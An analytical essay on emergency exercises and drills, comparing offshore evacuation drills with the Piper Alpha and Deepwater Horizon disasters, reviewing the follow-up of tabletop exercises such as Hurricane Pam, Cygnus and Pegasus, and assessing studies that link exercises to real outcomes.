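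People still have a motive to cheat when the formal penalty is removed, because they also want to avoid embarrassment. The San Francisco managers, for example, had just been through an expensive evacuation and a visit from journalists. Rouse and Parker's rule that each exercise should have one purpose may also apply to reports, because Beerens found in survey experiments that crisis managers valued different parts of an evaluation depending on whether they meant to learn from it or to hold someone to account.

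Since fiscal year 2018, the TSA has judged airport directors partly on whether their local detection rates stay close to those of the headquarters team, so a director gains nothing by inflating the local score. The gap between local and headquarters rates generally narrowed between late 2017 and early 2018, but two periods are too few to show that the rule caused this. A director could still cheat by warning screeners about both local and headquarters tests.

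The heaviest penalties should fall on people who leak scenarios, tamper with equipment or leave known faults unrepaired. Failing an honest test should bring a much lighter penalty, but it must still have consequences, because a site that cannot protect its uranium is dangerous even if no one is to blame. After the break-in at Y-12, the Energy Department stopped nuclear operations there until the guards had been retrained, which protected the public without anyone first having to decide who was at fault.

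## Offshore drills compared with real evacuations

The crews of the Piper Alpha platform in 1988 and the Deepwater Horizon rig in 2010 had both held evacuation drills before they had to abandon their burning installations. Investigators could therefore compare the drill records with survivors' accounts of what everyone did. Nobody could make such a comparison for the suspect 2003 test at Oak Ridge, because the armed attack it simulated never happened.

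### How people leave an installation

The offshore installation manager is normally in charge of a platform. When detectors pick up gas or fire, someone sounds the general alarm, and everyone without an emergency job goes to a muster station, usually in or near the living quarters. Somebody there counts heads against a list and reports to the manager. Anyone missing may be trapped, so the manager has to decide whether to risk a search party, and then whether the crew should stay and fight the fire, wait for helicopters or leave by lifeboat.

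Offshore lifeboats are usually enclosed, with an engine and a trained coxswain. Most hang from davits, small cranes that lower them to the sea on wires. The fallback is inflatable rafts, which have no engine and little protection against heat. People who can't reach either must climb down ladders or jump.

Larken (1995), in *Practical Emergency Management*, describes an imaginary manager dealing with a fire at night. Seven minutes after the explosion, the head count is still incomplete. Three men turn out to be missing, and the first helicopter is more than an hour away. Smoke can close the helicopter deck and the muster areas, and bad weather can rule out the boats. Larken, a retired rear admiral whose firm trained installation managers, once spent two hours in a lifeboat at night during a gale, under a terrified coxswain whom nobody had briefed.

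A drill can easily cover the alarm, the walk to the muster station and the head count, but the hardest decisions come after the point where the usual drill ends.

### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha restarted a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed a safety valve from its pipework. Gas leaked and exploded. The Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that the explosion knocked out the main power supply and the control room. Of the 226 people on board, 165 died, as did two rescuers.

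The Scottish judge Lord Cullen led the public inquiry. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a condensed account of Cullen's findings, lists several failures of preparation:

- The rules required an evacuation drill every week, but in one six-month period the crew recorded only 13.
- In the three years before the disaster, nobody had held a full-scale shutdown drill.
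- Safety training for new arrivals was brief and uneven, and staff often waived it for people who said they had worked offshore before. Several survivors had never learned where the life rafts were or how to launch them.
- Platform managers had no training in how to respond to an emergency on a neighbouring platform.

The missed drills probably did not cause most of the deaths. Many of the crew gathered in the accommodation block and waited, as they had been trained to do. Smoke filled the block, no further instructions came, and 81 people died there from smoke inhalation. The survivors reached the sea on their own initiative, some by jumping from a great height. If the crew had held all 26 drills and practised the same muster each time, even more of them might have gone to the block and stayed there.

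The Energy Secretary, John Wakeham, told Parliament that Cullen had concluded far fewer of those men might have died if somebody had told them to escape by any means they could (Hansard, 1990). Jumping was dangerous too. The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha* lists the causes of death as smoke inhalation for 109 people, drowning for 13 and injuries, including burns, for 11. No cause was established for another four, and searchers never found the other 30.

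On Piper Alpha, the installation manager was supposed to give the order to leave but did not. Flight Safety Australia's *Piper Alpha after 35 years* quotes the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, who thought the manager probably knew that the exits and lifeboats were out of reach, and that this may have contributed to a panic that left the manager unable to function. A drill in which the manager always takes charge can't show what happens when the manager doesn't. Lochbaum's idea for nuclear exercises, removing a leading participant without warning, would have tested this directly.

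Oil pipelines from other platforms met at Piper Alpha and kept feeding the fire after the first explosion. The managers on those platforms knew that something was wrong but not how bad it was. They assumed that someone would tell them to shut down if necessary, but the explosion had cut off Piper Alpha's communications. They took between 30 and 60 minutes to shut down. A joint exercise with Piper Alpha's radio switched off would probably have exposed that assumption in one morning, but no company could have arranged it alone because the platforms had different owners or operators.

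Prompt action by the neighbouring platforms might not have saved Piper Alpha. The failure of the gas pipelines destroyed it, and they were so long and wide that emptying them would have taken several days. Stopping the oil earlier would have given the first fire less fuel, but nobody can say how many minutes that would have gained for the men inside.

### Examining the person in charge

Cullen made 106 recommendations. The main one was that every operator should write a safety case, a detailed argument that its installation is safe enough, and have the regulator accept it. The case had to cover a temporary refuge for the crew and the means of evacuation, escape and rescue. Responsibility for offshore safety moved to Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). According to HSE (1995), regulations made in 1992 put some of the principal recommendations into law. Larken describes further regulations,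 new in 1995, on fire, explosion and emergency response.

A safety case could also become what Clarke calls a fantasy document. Cullen tried to prevent this by requiring operators to audit regularly whether they were following their safety cases, and the regulator to check those audits.

Cullen also thought that installation managers needed an ability to command that was "not a feature of normal management posts" (quoted in Larken). Companies had mostly chosen managers to run production. A fire chief may command hundreds of fires, but Larken estimates that a plant manager meets a major emergency once or twice in a career, if at all. Fire chiefs can often trust the first workable plan that comes to mind because they have seen similar fires before. Installation managers lack that experience, so their first plan would be a guess.

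HSE's *The selection and training of offshore installation managers for crisis management* (1992) reports research into better ways to choose and train these managers. The researchers surveyed 38 companies in Britain and nine in Norway, and interviewed 16 managers who had handled a real emergency. They also compared managers' personality test results with how well they handled a simulated emergency, but the comparison was too small to support more than preliminary conclusions. Their 27 recommendations covered the use of simulated emergencies and formal assessment.

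Simulated emergencies are now central to how the industry judges offshore installation managers. OPITO, the offshore training standards body, wants employers to treat a manager's performance in them as a major factor, alongside training, appraisal at work and past experience. According to 3t Training Services' *OPITO Offshore Installation Manager (OIM) Controlling Emergencies Competence Assessment*, a typical assessment lasts two days. The manager faces three or four emergencies in a simulator that copies the main features of their own installation.

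OPITO is right to ask for other evidence, because four passes are a small sample. By the formula for runs of passes, a manager who handled all four scenarios well could still have a failure rate as high as 53 per cent. The assessment also measures maximum performance, because the manager knows assessors are watching.

An assessor in a drill can see how a manager behaves but has no real fire against which to judge the manager's decisions. Lyons (2000), in *Evaluation of a Task Performance Resource Constraint Model*, a doctoral thesis on offshore emergencies, complained that assessment relied on experts' judgement of managers' behaviour rather than its effects. Judging behaviour is still reasonable, because a good decision can end badly and the outcome in a simulator depends on its programmers' assumptions about how fire spreads.

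Simulators seem to expose some weaknesses that ordinary work hides. Larken repeatedly watched managers under pressure abandon the overall plan and get drawn into damage control or the details of the head count. Others denied there was a problem, busied themselves with trivia or froze. Larken sold this kind of training but conceded that nothing substitutes for real experience. Frightened managers in a simulator are afraid of failing the test, and nobody knows how closely that resembles the fear of dying.

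### Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon was a floating drilling rig owned by Transocean and working for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. Its engines kept it above the well, and a long pipe connected it to the seabed. At about 21:50 on 20 April 2010, gas from the well reached the rig and exploded. Eleven people died and 115 escaped.

The US Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) describes weekly fire and abandonment drills that had little in common with the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The fire drill always began at 10:30 on Sunday, so the crew expected it. The drilling crew usually reported on the drill floor instead of mustering with everyone else, because someone had to watch the well. Outside contractors were excused from the drills. According to the record of the drill on 18 April, two days before the explosion, the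 fire team disliked wearing their hoods because they were hot. The installation manager added that the crew should treat drills as "the real deal".

The investigation makes it possible to compare what the crew had practised with what they then did.

| Task | Practice before the disaster | On 20 April 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Putting on lifejackets | Part of the drills | The crew did it as practised |
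| Lowering and driving lifeboats | Regular lowering, engine starts and launches into the sea | Both boats reached a supply ship safely |
| Counting everyone | Weekly, usually without the drilling crew or contractors | The count collapsed in the panic, and the first full one came over an hour later, on the supply ship |
| Launching a raft | The crew worked the davit weekly, with no record of ever inflating a raft | The davit jammed, and the raft went down still tied to the rig |
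| Abandoning the rig during a blowout | Never, as far as a senior officer knew | Key officers had duties elsewhere while the boats filled |

The lifeboat drills deserve credit. About 100 people left in two boats, in darkness and with debris falling, and the Coast Guard thought the crew's earlier practice had been critical. But people in the boats could not work out the colour-coded harnesses, and the crew had to lift a badly burned man off his stretcher because the stretcher would not fit. On one boat, the coxswain meant to turn on the air supply and the cooling water spray but never did.

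The crew did best at the tasks they had practised with the real equipment. That pattern comes from a single night, and some of the practised tasks, such as putting on a lifejacket, were also much easier than others, such as counting frightened people in the dark.

#### The raft

Ten people were still on board after the lifeboats left. They tried to launch a raft, but a rope shackled to the davit stopped it from swinging out until a technician freed it with a small tool. Seven people got into the raft as it filled with smoke. The other three, including the captain, jumped. After the raft had descended about 35 feet, a line still tying it to the rig pulled tight and tipped it on its side, and an injured man fell off his stretcher. In the water, nobody could find the raft's knife. BP had banned the crew from carrying their own, so a rescue boat had to bring one.

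The rules required training with these rafts every four months, including inflating and lowering one "when practicable". The Coast Guard criticised that wording because it let an operator skip the most important part of the training. The davit's maker and the raft's maker also listed the steps in different orders in their instructions, and only the raft's maker reminded crews to untie the line. One full rehearsal could have revealed all these problems, though not the effects of the smoke and heat.

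#### People and boats with two jobs

The rig's emergency plan put the captain in charge of one lifeboat and the chief mate in charge of the other. The chief mate also led the fire team, and the captain had to command the emergency from the control room. Neither was at the boats while they filled. The plan named deputies, but a Transocean operations manager gave the order to launch both boats.

One of the lifeboats was also the rig's rescue boat. When people started jumping into the sea, the senior officer on watch chose not to use it because that would have taken it away from the evacuation. The officer instead called the supply ship Damon B. Bankston, whose small fast boat helped at least 15 people. The ship happened to be alongside, and no rule required such a ship to be there.

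A fire drill and an abandonment drill can each go perfectly, with the mate at the fire in one and at the lifeboat in the other. The two duties conflict only when a fire leads to an abandonment. Transocean listed a blowout among the rig's major hazards, so its planners did not need unusual imagination to write that scenario. Jackson and McKay's point that drills miss faults between one function and the next applies to the whole training programme here.

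#### Who could disconnect the rig

The rig had an emergency system for sealing the well and cutting itself free, but it was unclear whether the captain or the installation manager could order its use. The manager was in charge while the rig was connected to a well, and the captain took over in an emergency. Transocean had adopted this arrangement after the Marshall Islands, where the rig was registered, misclassified the rig through a clerical error. When the explosions came, nobody announced that command had passed to the captain. The captain did not know that a captain could order the disconnection, and asked the manager for permission.

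The confusion probably didn't change the result, because a technician had already pressed the button without waiting for either of them, and the signal never left the control panel. An order before the explosions might have worked, but the bridge had very little time. The procedure called for the general alarm after two gas alarms. The bridge received several, but the officer on watch did not sound the general alarm until the explosions, later explaining, "It was a lot to take in." That officer had also never been trained to tell the engine room to shut down the engines, which may have ignited the gas.

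The investigators suggested that a visit by BP and Transocean executives that evening had distracted senior staff from the well and might explain why they did not follow the emergency procedures. A critic, in gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*, called one such finding an opinion and said that an executive had noticed something odd at the well and offered to help. Even if the visit did distract the staff, it is a weak explanation for the failures in the evacuation, because a crew that has learned its procedures well can follow them with visitors aboard.

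#### How much better drills could have done

Better drills might not have saved any of the eleven who died. Witnesses last saw all of them on or near the drill floor or in the rooms that held the drilling mud, and investigators believe the explosions killed those on the drill floor. The chief mate tried to reach an injured crane operator, but further explosions forced the mate back.

The Coast Guard also thought that routine fire drills might have made the crew complacent and so affected their response to the fire. There is little evidence for this. The fire team gave up almost at once, but the investigators called that decision reasonable because the rig had no electricity and all its fire pumps were electric. The crew would have learned about this problem from a drill that began with the power off, but not from taking their Sunday morning drills more seriously.

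### Equipment with valid certificates

On the day of the disaster, the Deepwater Horizon held all its required safety certificates. Coast Guard examinations of foreign-registered rigs like it include watching an emergency drill, and its 2008 and 2009 examinations had raised no safety concerns. The regulations did not require anyone to test the rig's evacuation plan in an exercise.

In September 2009 surveyors from the American Bureau of Shipping, a private body that certifies ships, found no problems that affected the rig's ability to prevent a fire or explosion. BP's auditors then inspected the rig and found faults in its fire and gas systems, ventilation and fire doors. They also tested the four electric pumps that remove water from the hull, and three failed to draw any. The Bureau's surveyors returned in December, listed no deficiencies and called the rig's condition clean and acceptable.

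The two groups had different purposes, and the surveyors may have looked at different equipment. But BP was paying for the rig and had a strong interest in knowing whether it worked, while the Bureau was working from checklists, partly on behalf of the Marshall Islands, whose officials never visited.

Companies did not always repair the faults that audits and tests found. In September 2009 the auditors reported that the ladders from the rig's deck to the sea were badly damaged, and allowed six months for repairs. Days before the explosion, inspectors hired by Transocean found that the ladders still needed replacing. The officer who jumped knew that the last 15 to 20 feet of ladder were useless. On Piper Alpha, a test in May 1988 found about half the sprinkler heads blocked in the part of the platform where the fires were worst two months later. The company had known of blockages since 1984,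 and its project to replace the pipes was behind schedule.

Norwegian companies use many free-fall lifeboats, which slide off a ramp and drop into the sea with everyone strapped in. These boats had the necessary approvals, but in a 2005 test launch, one on the Veslefrikk field suffered damage to its upper structure. The companies then examined the other free-fall boats on their installations and found weaknesses across the fleet. Boarding drills, however frequent or fast, would not have shown whether a boat could survive the fall.

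### When the drill is the danger

Live drills also kill people. In a safety study published in 2001, Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch reviewed about ten years of accidents with lifeboats and their launching gear. The accidents happened during drills and tests, with experienced sailors doing or supervising the work. They injured 87 people and killed 12 seafarers, 16 per cent of all the lives lost on the merchant ships in the branch's records.

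Floating rigs also have no ship's side to shelter a small boat from the waves, which makes lifeboat drills harder. The Deepwater Horizon's captain testified that recovering a lifeboat required extremely calm weather, and that in other conditions "it's not worth putting the crew at risk". A captain with that view will consider a launch not practicable on many days. The international code for drilling rigs also became less demanding in 2009, when it dropped several detailed requirements for drills, including weekly operation of the raft davits. The Coast Guard expected this to cause more confusion in real accidents.

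The objection is a good one against lowering full boats for practice, but most of the trouble on the Deepwater Horizon happened before the boats left the deck. There were problems with the head count, the harnesses and the stretcher, as well as a jammed davit and a forgotten line on the raft. Crews could rehearse all of that with the boat secured and nobody hanging over the sea. They could include the drilling crew and contractors by splitting the drill over two shifts.

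A crowded boarding drill would also test whether the boats have enough seats. The design standard assumed a person of 82.5 kilograms, but the average offshore worker weighs about 95, and a stretcher takes up eight to ten places. A BP vice president had to squeeze into a seat in one of the boats that night.

The launch needs separate tests. A crew can lower an empty boat with weights in place of passengers, then board it by ladder once it is afloat to practise driving. Engineers can drop a free-fall boat with instrumented dummies strapped into the seats. Crews can also launch a raft empty, which would have been enough to show the crew what happens when a line is left untied. Coxswains can practise launching in high waves and smoke in a simulator, where mistakes don't injure anyone, though this doesn't test whether their own boat's engine will start.

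All of these carry some risk, because people have to handle heavy equipment at height. Operators can reduce it by launching less often, and can learn more from each launch by changing the crew and conditions each time. If a company never launches its boats, its crew avoid the danger of practice but use the boats for the first time in an emergency.

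## Tabletop exercises and what became of their findings

A government cannot rehearse a pandemic with its whole population, so for emergencies of that size officials mostly talk through the response in tabletop exercises. AI companies have begun to do the same. These exercises often expose serious faults in plans. Officials learned of such faults more than a year before both Hurricane Katrina and Covid-19, but did not finish fixing them.

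### How a tabletop runs

The organisers need a scenario and the people who would have to make decisions in it. Suppose the ammonia warehouse invites the fire brigade, the police, the hospital and the head of a nearby school to spend an afternoon working through a large leak. The facilitator tells them that it is 14:00, gas is escaping and two workers are missing. Each player explains what they would do and whom they would call. The facilitator then moves the clock to 14:20 and adds a new development, called an inject, in which the wind has turned and the cloud is drifting towards the school. At 15:00 the hospital has eleven patients and wants to know how many more to expect. A note-taker records every point where the players disagreed or didn't know the answer, and those notes become the after-action report.

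An afternoon like this can reveal several kinds of fault:

- **Unclear authority:** the police think the fire commander decides whether to evacuate the school, and the fire commander thinks the head teacher does.
- **Missing contacts:** nobody has a number for the school after its office closes.
- **Conflicting assumptions:** the fire brigade expects the warehouse staff to have closed the valve, while the staff expect to wait outside for firefighters with breathing equipment.
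- **Undecided thresholds:** everyone would evacuate the neighbours "if it gets bad", but nobody has settled which detector reading counts as bad.

People who rarely meet can hold such conflicting beliefs for years, and the easiest way to find out is to put them in one room. A tabletop can reveal these conflicts better than a full-scale exercise. If the wind in the live scenario blows away from the school, participants never have to settle who would evacuate it, whereas a tabletop facilitator can try both wind directions in ten minutes.

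Jackson and McKay offer a way to choose injects that relies less on the planners' own experience. The planners map the whole response, which shows them if they have forgotten to invite an organisation that it depends on. For each part of the map, they then list what could go wrong with planning and organisation, equipment, people, and outside conditions. A tabletop really tests only planning and organisation. For example, the facilitator can announce that a pump has failed, but the exercise can't show whether the pump would fail in a real emergency.

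A tabletop can't reveal broken equipment, slow crews or how people cope on the third night without sleep. Its main limitation is that the players only describe what they would do. The manager of Piper Alpha, who never gave the order to abandon the platform, would surely have told a facilitator that the manager gives that order. Most of the American health departments that claimed to have a process for urgent calls fell short when researchers tested them. A player who says "I would shut it down at once" shows that they know the right answer, but this is much weaker evidence that they would do it at three in the morning with a superior on the phone asking for another hour.

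### Hurricane Pam

In July 2004 FEMA gathered about 300 federal, state and local officials in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, to plan for a fictional storm called Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, the storm had winds of 120 miles an hour, sent water over the levees around New Orleans, drove more than a million people from their homes and destroyed at least half a million buildings. The planners expected more than 60,000 deaths. Thirteen months later, on 29 August 2005, Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80 per cent of the city.

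Pam was closer to a planning workshop than to a test. The officials split into groups and drafted plans for rescue, shelter, medical care and clearing debris. They concentrated on what would happen after the storm arrived and gave much less attention to evacuating people without cars beforehand. They foresaw that rescuers would leave people on patches of dry ground, who would then need buses to shelters. But the transport plan was unfinished when Katrina struck, and thousands of people waited for days at the Superdome, at the convention centre and on raised highways.

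A House of Representatives committee concluded in February 2006 that officials had only partly applied the lessons of the Hurricane Pam exercise. Senator Susan Collins, who led the Senate's investigation, said that FEMA had cancelled follow-up sessions in early 2005 because it could not find about $15,000 for participants' travel.

The White House review, also published that February, found the same pattern in an April 2005 exercise that rehearsed the government's response to terrorist attacks. Earlier exercises had already identified many of the weaknesses that appeared. The review attributed this partly to the lack of any system for following up the lessons.

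### Exercise Cygnus

The British government's 2016 pandemic exercise is better documented, because the UK Covid-19 Inquiry later obtained the minutes and action lists. The inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) reconstructs what became of the exercise.

Exercise Cygnus lasted three days in October 2016 and involved more than 950 people from government, the health service, local emergency partnerships and prisons. It was a command post exercise, similar to what FEMA calls a functional exercise. Ministers and officials held four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre, but hospitals did not move any patients. In the scenario, influenza had been spreading for seven weeks and would infect up to half the population, killing between 200,000 and 400,000 people.

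The after-action report listed 22 detailed lessons and concluded that Britain's preparations were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Hospitals, care homes and the services that handle the dead had no way to expand quickly. Officials had relied on what they remembered of the 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of consulting the plans. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, which would then need a great deal of support.

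Ministers discussed pandemic flu in February 2017, but the minutes don't mention that conclusion. The ministers did agree to consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home, to plan for different kinds of pandemic, and to look at more radical ways of slowing transmission. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board then took over the work, and its April 2017 plan left out all three.

The board's progress was slow:

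- In August 2017 the official in charge of civil emergencies warned that the programme lacked resources.
- The board had promised to finish by early 2018. That April, ministers reported that there was more to do and set out another year of work.
- From November 2018 the board did not meet for a year, while officials prepared for the possibility of leaving the European Union without a deal.
- In June 2020, in the middle of the Covid-19 pandemic, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete.

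Matt Hancock, who became Health Secretary in July 2018, told the Inquiry that he had been reassured to hear about the board because there was "a resourced structure to make it happen". The board had come to resemble the fantasy documents that Clarke describes, although nobody seems to have intended to mislead.

The officials had an excuse, since a no-deal exit had a date and a pandemic did not. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, argued that the exit planning had even helped, because it left the government with about 15,000 extra staff whom it could redeploy. The Inquiry also heard evidence of other benefits, such as larger stocks of critical medicines, but it concluded that the board would have missed its deadline even without the exit planning. The Cabinet Office had also been directly involved in at least 32 emergencies since 2009 that forced it to juggle priorities.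 With interruptions this common, a programme of corrections that needs an uninterrupted year will seldom finish.

Finishing it would still have left a large gap, because Cygnus simulated influenza. The scenario began in the seventh week of the pandemic, so nobody practised stopping the disease early. In February 2016 English officials had held a separate exercise, called Alice, on MERS, a dangerous disease caused by a coronavirus. Nobody in the health department or its public health agency compared the two exercises and asked how Britain would slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic. Before Covid-19, no British exercise had included mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown.

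The Inquiry concluded that Britain would have been "far better prepared" if it had properly implemented the lessons of its past exercises. This is easy to believe for protective equipment, hospital capacity and care homes, which came up repeatedly. It is harder to believe for mass testing based on Cygnus alone, but other exercises and outbreaks had also pointed to the need for testing, tracing and isolation.

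### Exercise Pegasus

The government's next exercise on this scale was Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025. According to NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus*, it was a Tier 1 exercise, meaning that ministers took part and COBR met, and the first of its kind in nearly a decade. A ministerial statement republished in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025) describes a scenario in which a new enterovirus emerged on a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. Participants dealt with the virus's emergence on 18 September, its containment on 9 October and the effort to limit the damage on 30 October.

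The design corrected two faults in Cygnus by using a disease other than influenza and having the players face it from the start. It was worse at imitating the strain of a long emergency. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 15th January 2026* (2026), Baroness Finn objected that a real pandemic is relentless and exhausting, whereas the players had weeks off between phases. The minister, Baroness Anderson, replied that focus groups and other methods had made the exercise as realistic as possible. Her reply didn't address fatigue, which probably no exercise of 6,000 professionals could reproduce. Lord Scriven said that the local resilience forums, the partnerships of councils and emergency services, were now clearer about their roles but lacked the money to keep the staff they had trained.

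Little has been published about the results. The health department's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (DHSC, 2026) draws on early findings, but only in general terms, such as the need for a wider circle of scientific advisers and for the four nations to work together. The exercise also tested a draft response plan for respiratory diseases, which DHSC promised to revise and then adapt for diseases that spread in other ways. The department promised the full report by winter 2026.

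The Inquiry had recommended a report within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six. Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control* (2025) records a minister's answer that live participation in Pegasus ended on 5 November 2025, so a report published in December 2026 would be about ten months late. The government can reply that the exercise wasn't over, because it planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for summer 2026. But counting from the end of the last phase would let a government postpone its deadline by adding phases, and would delay the reporting of faults that players found on the first day.

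Some of the faults were known before Pegasus began. *Pandemic pandemonium*, an article in the local government magazine The MJ, describes a preparatory tabletop exercise called Solaris, after which 17 local resilience forums complained of inconsistent guidance and a shortage of resources. Without a full report and an action plan, outsiders can't check whether anyone has dealt with these complaints.

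### Missed problems, wrong emergencies and unfinished repairs

Organisers may never notice a problem. When two experts on health inequality examined material from 12 British exercises for the Inquiry, they found no mention of the particular needs of vulnerable people. Organisers may also rehearse the wrong emergency, as the British did with influenza and the Japanese did before Fukushima. Or they may find a problem, record it and fail to fix it.

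The best documented of these failures is that identified problems were not fully fixed. Pam and Cygnus are the best-known examples. Others are the American counter-terrorism exercise of 2005 and the nine airport vulnerabilities that the TSA had not formally resolved by 2018. The Inquiry found that testing, tracing, isolation, hospital capacity and border controls came up repeatedly in British exercises between 2003 and 2016.

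Unfinished repairs may not be the most common failure. They are easier for investigators to find because they leave a dated report and a list of open items, whereas a problem that nobody noticed leaves no trace until the disaster. They are also the easiest failure to measure and the most wasteful, because the organisation has already paid to discover the fault.

#### Measuring the corrections

The obvious measure is the correction rate, the share of an exercise's corrections that the organisation has completed by the date it promised. Britain had completed 8 of the 22 corrections from Cygnus, or 36 per cent, after 44 months. Beerens points out that evaluations lead to improvement only if organisations use them.

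For an outsider, a correction rate is better evidence than the result of the exercise. The result depends on the scenario, the day and the people on duty, while the correction rate reflects how the organisation behaves for the rest of the year. An exercise also yields only one pass or fail but perhaps twenty corrections. These corrections are not independent, however, because a single diversion of staff can stop most of them, as happened in Britain.

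The percentage of recommendations completed can still mislead, because organisations usually do the easy repairs first. Scotland had completed 14 of the 22 Cygnus recommendations (64 per cent) when the pandemic struck, a better rate than the United Kingdom as a whole. The eight that remained included fitting protective masks to staff, expanding social care and replacing the 2011 pandemic strategy. The few recommendations that matter most therefore need a separate count.

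The list can also be too short. If the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board had completed every item in its work plan, it would have scored 100 per cent without addressing the three questions that ministers had raised in February 2017. The people who judged the exercise should therefore draw up the list, and those who must do the work should not be able to shorten it.

Correcting every problem an exercise finds does not make up for rehearsing the wrong emergency. The Inquiry therefore recommended that a "red team" of outside experts challenge the planning of each exercise, and that Britain hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. It admitted that exercises are expensive and distract ministers from more urgent matters. Only studies of outcomes can show whether organisations that complete their corrections then perform better in real emergencies.

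### Does hindsight pick the examples?

Governments hold many exercises, and people remember the ones that resembled a later disaster. The Inquiry's timeline of key British exercises from 2003 to 2018 has 13 entries, covering influenza, SARS, MERS and Ebola among others, so one of them was quite likely to resemble the next pandemic. People reading the Cygnus report today also know which of its 22 lessons turned out to matter.

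Neither Pam nor Cygnus predicted the later emergency very accurately. Cygnus simulated an influenza pandemic rather than a coronavirus one. The Pam planners expected more than thirty times as many deaths as Katrina caused. The actual toll was lower largely because most residents of New Orleans left before the storm.

However, the criticism that problems went unfixed does not depend on whether the exercises predicted later events. Anyone who looked in the spring of 2018 could have seen that the readiness board had missed its own deadline, and the warning about resources dates from the summer of 2017. The TSA's vulnerabilities were also unresolved, although no attack had followed.

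Hindsight probably distorts the figures, because nobody holds a public inquiry into an exercise whose corrections worked or whose uncorrected faults never mattered. The 36 per cent for Cygnus may therefore be worse than usual, but studying disasters can't show whether it is. To find out, governments would have to count the completed corrections from every exercise as the deadlines pass, before anyone knows which emergency is coming.

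The Inquiry's proposed public archive of exercise reports and action plans would make that possible in Britain. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) links to a public dashboard on the Inquiry's recommendations, updated in November 2026. Officials could track the corrections from Pegasus in the same way.

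## Studies that link exercises to real outcomes

Exercises may make people better at handling emergencies, so that a hospital whose staff practise saves patients it would otherwise have lost. Exercise results may also predict performance, so that hospitals with high scores do better in real emergencies than those with low scores. Either claim can be true without the other. If every ward learns a lot from a mock emergency and all of them pass, the exercise has worked as training, but the results cannot show which ward is weakest. An exercise that taught nobody anything could still identify the weak wards. A manager deciding whether to pay for exercises mainly wants to know whether they improve staff, while a regulator who accepts a pass as proof of capability is relying on it to predict performance in a real emergency.

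### What researchers have measured

Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues (2017), in *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?*, reviewed 86 studies of exercises for health workers, 65 of them American. Participants learned more about plans and procedures and felt more competent and confident. The most common benefit for organisations was finding gaps in their plans. Only a few studies looked at long-term effects on people's work or on a real emergency, so the reviewers could not tell whether the gains lasted or improved emergency response.

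Confidence is easy to measure but hard to interpret. *Evaluation of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) reports conflicting evidence on how well participants judge themselves. European guidance warns that they tend to be too generous, but some studies found that their ratings matched those of outside evaluators, and one found that they were harsher. The researchers then designed their own questionnaire, and when 27 people filled it in twice, two weeks apart, only some parts gave consistent answers.

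*Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*, a review by Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues, compared live exercises with Emergo, a much cheaper method. Players stand at whiteboards and move symbols that represent patients, staff and equipment. They work in real time, and each patient's card lists the injuries and how long treatment takes. British hospitals could count an Emergo exercise as a live one until the rules changed in 2016. The review found that both methods exposed gaps in plans and helped staff understand their roles.

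The review is weak evidence that the two methods are equally good. Only six of its 36 studies covered Emergo-type exercises, and none of those six reported on teamwork or command. The reviewers did not assess the quality of the studies, and five studies did not describe how results were judged. A hospital could reasonably use Emergo to look for faults in its plan, but the review gives little basis for deciding which method better prepares staff for a real emergency.

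### The Manchester Arena bombing

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people as a crowd left the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed medical treatment. Two months earlier, health staff in the city had held two exercises on this kind of attack. Elsa was a tabletop exercise for 108 people, mostly commanders. Socrates used Emergo to simulate a bombing and gun attack at Manchester airport with 187 casualties. Both tested a new plan that fixed in advance how many patients each hospital would receive, so that ambulance controllers would not have to phone round for beds.

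Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to the 2017 attacks in Britain, 79 of them in Manchester. The 36 who had taken part in a recent exercise and the 50 who had not gave similar answers on 17 of 18 measures, including how well they had performed, how clear their roles were and how well their organisation had communicated. They differed on how well their own training had prepared them, which the exercised group rated at 3.61 on average and the others at 3.06. Comparing 18 measures will often produce one statistically significant difference by chance, but this one was large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

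The study collected only the opinions of people who chose to reply, months after the event, so the researchers overstate their findings when they call them "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response. Three of the researchers worked for the emergency response department of Public Health England when the exercises took place, though not in the teams that ran them.

The survey was also badly suited to finding the most likely benefits. In interviews with 21 of the Manchester staff, one said that commanders would not have used the new plan on the night without the confidence they had gained from Socrates. Another had learned in the exercise to keep operating theatres free for head injuries, and believed this had saved lives. A third described simple faults in the supply of blood that the exercise had exposed and staff had since fixed. Any benefit from these changes would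 have reached everyone on duty, including people who had missed the exercises, so a comparison between colleagues could not detect it. Researchers would have to compare Manchester with a city that had suffered a similar attack without exercising first. The researchers did invite staff who had responded to two attacks in London, but only seven replied.

Twenty-four of 28 Socrates participants said the exercise had made a difference to their response, compared with five of 13 Elsa participants. Most of those who replied had hands-on jobs, which Socrates practised and Elsa mostly did not, so commanders might have answered differently. Staff also said it helped to have practised so recently, and one doubted that they would have done as well six months later.

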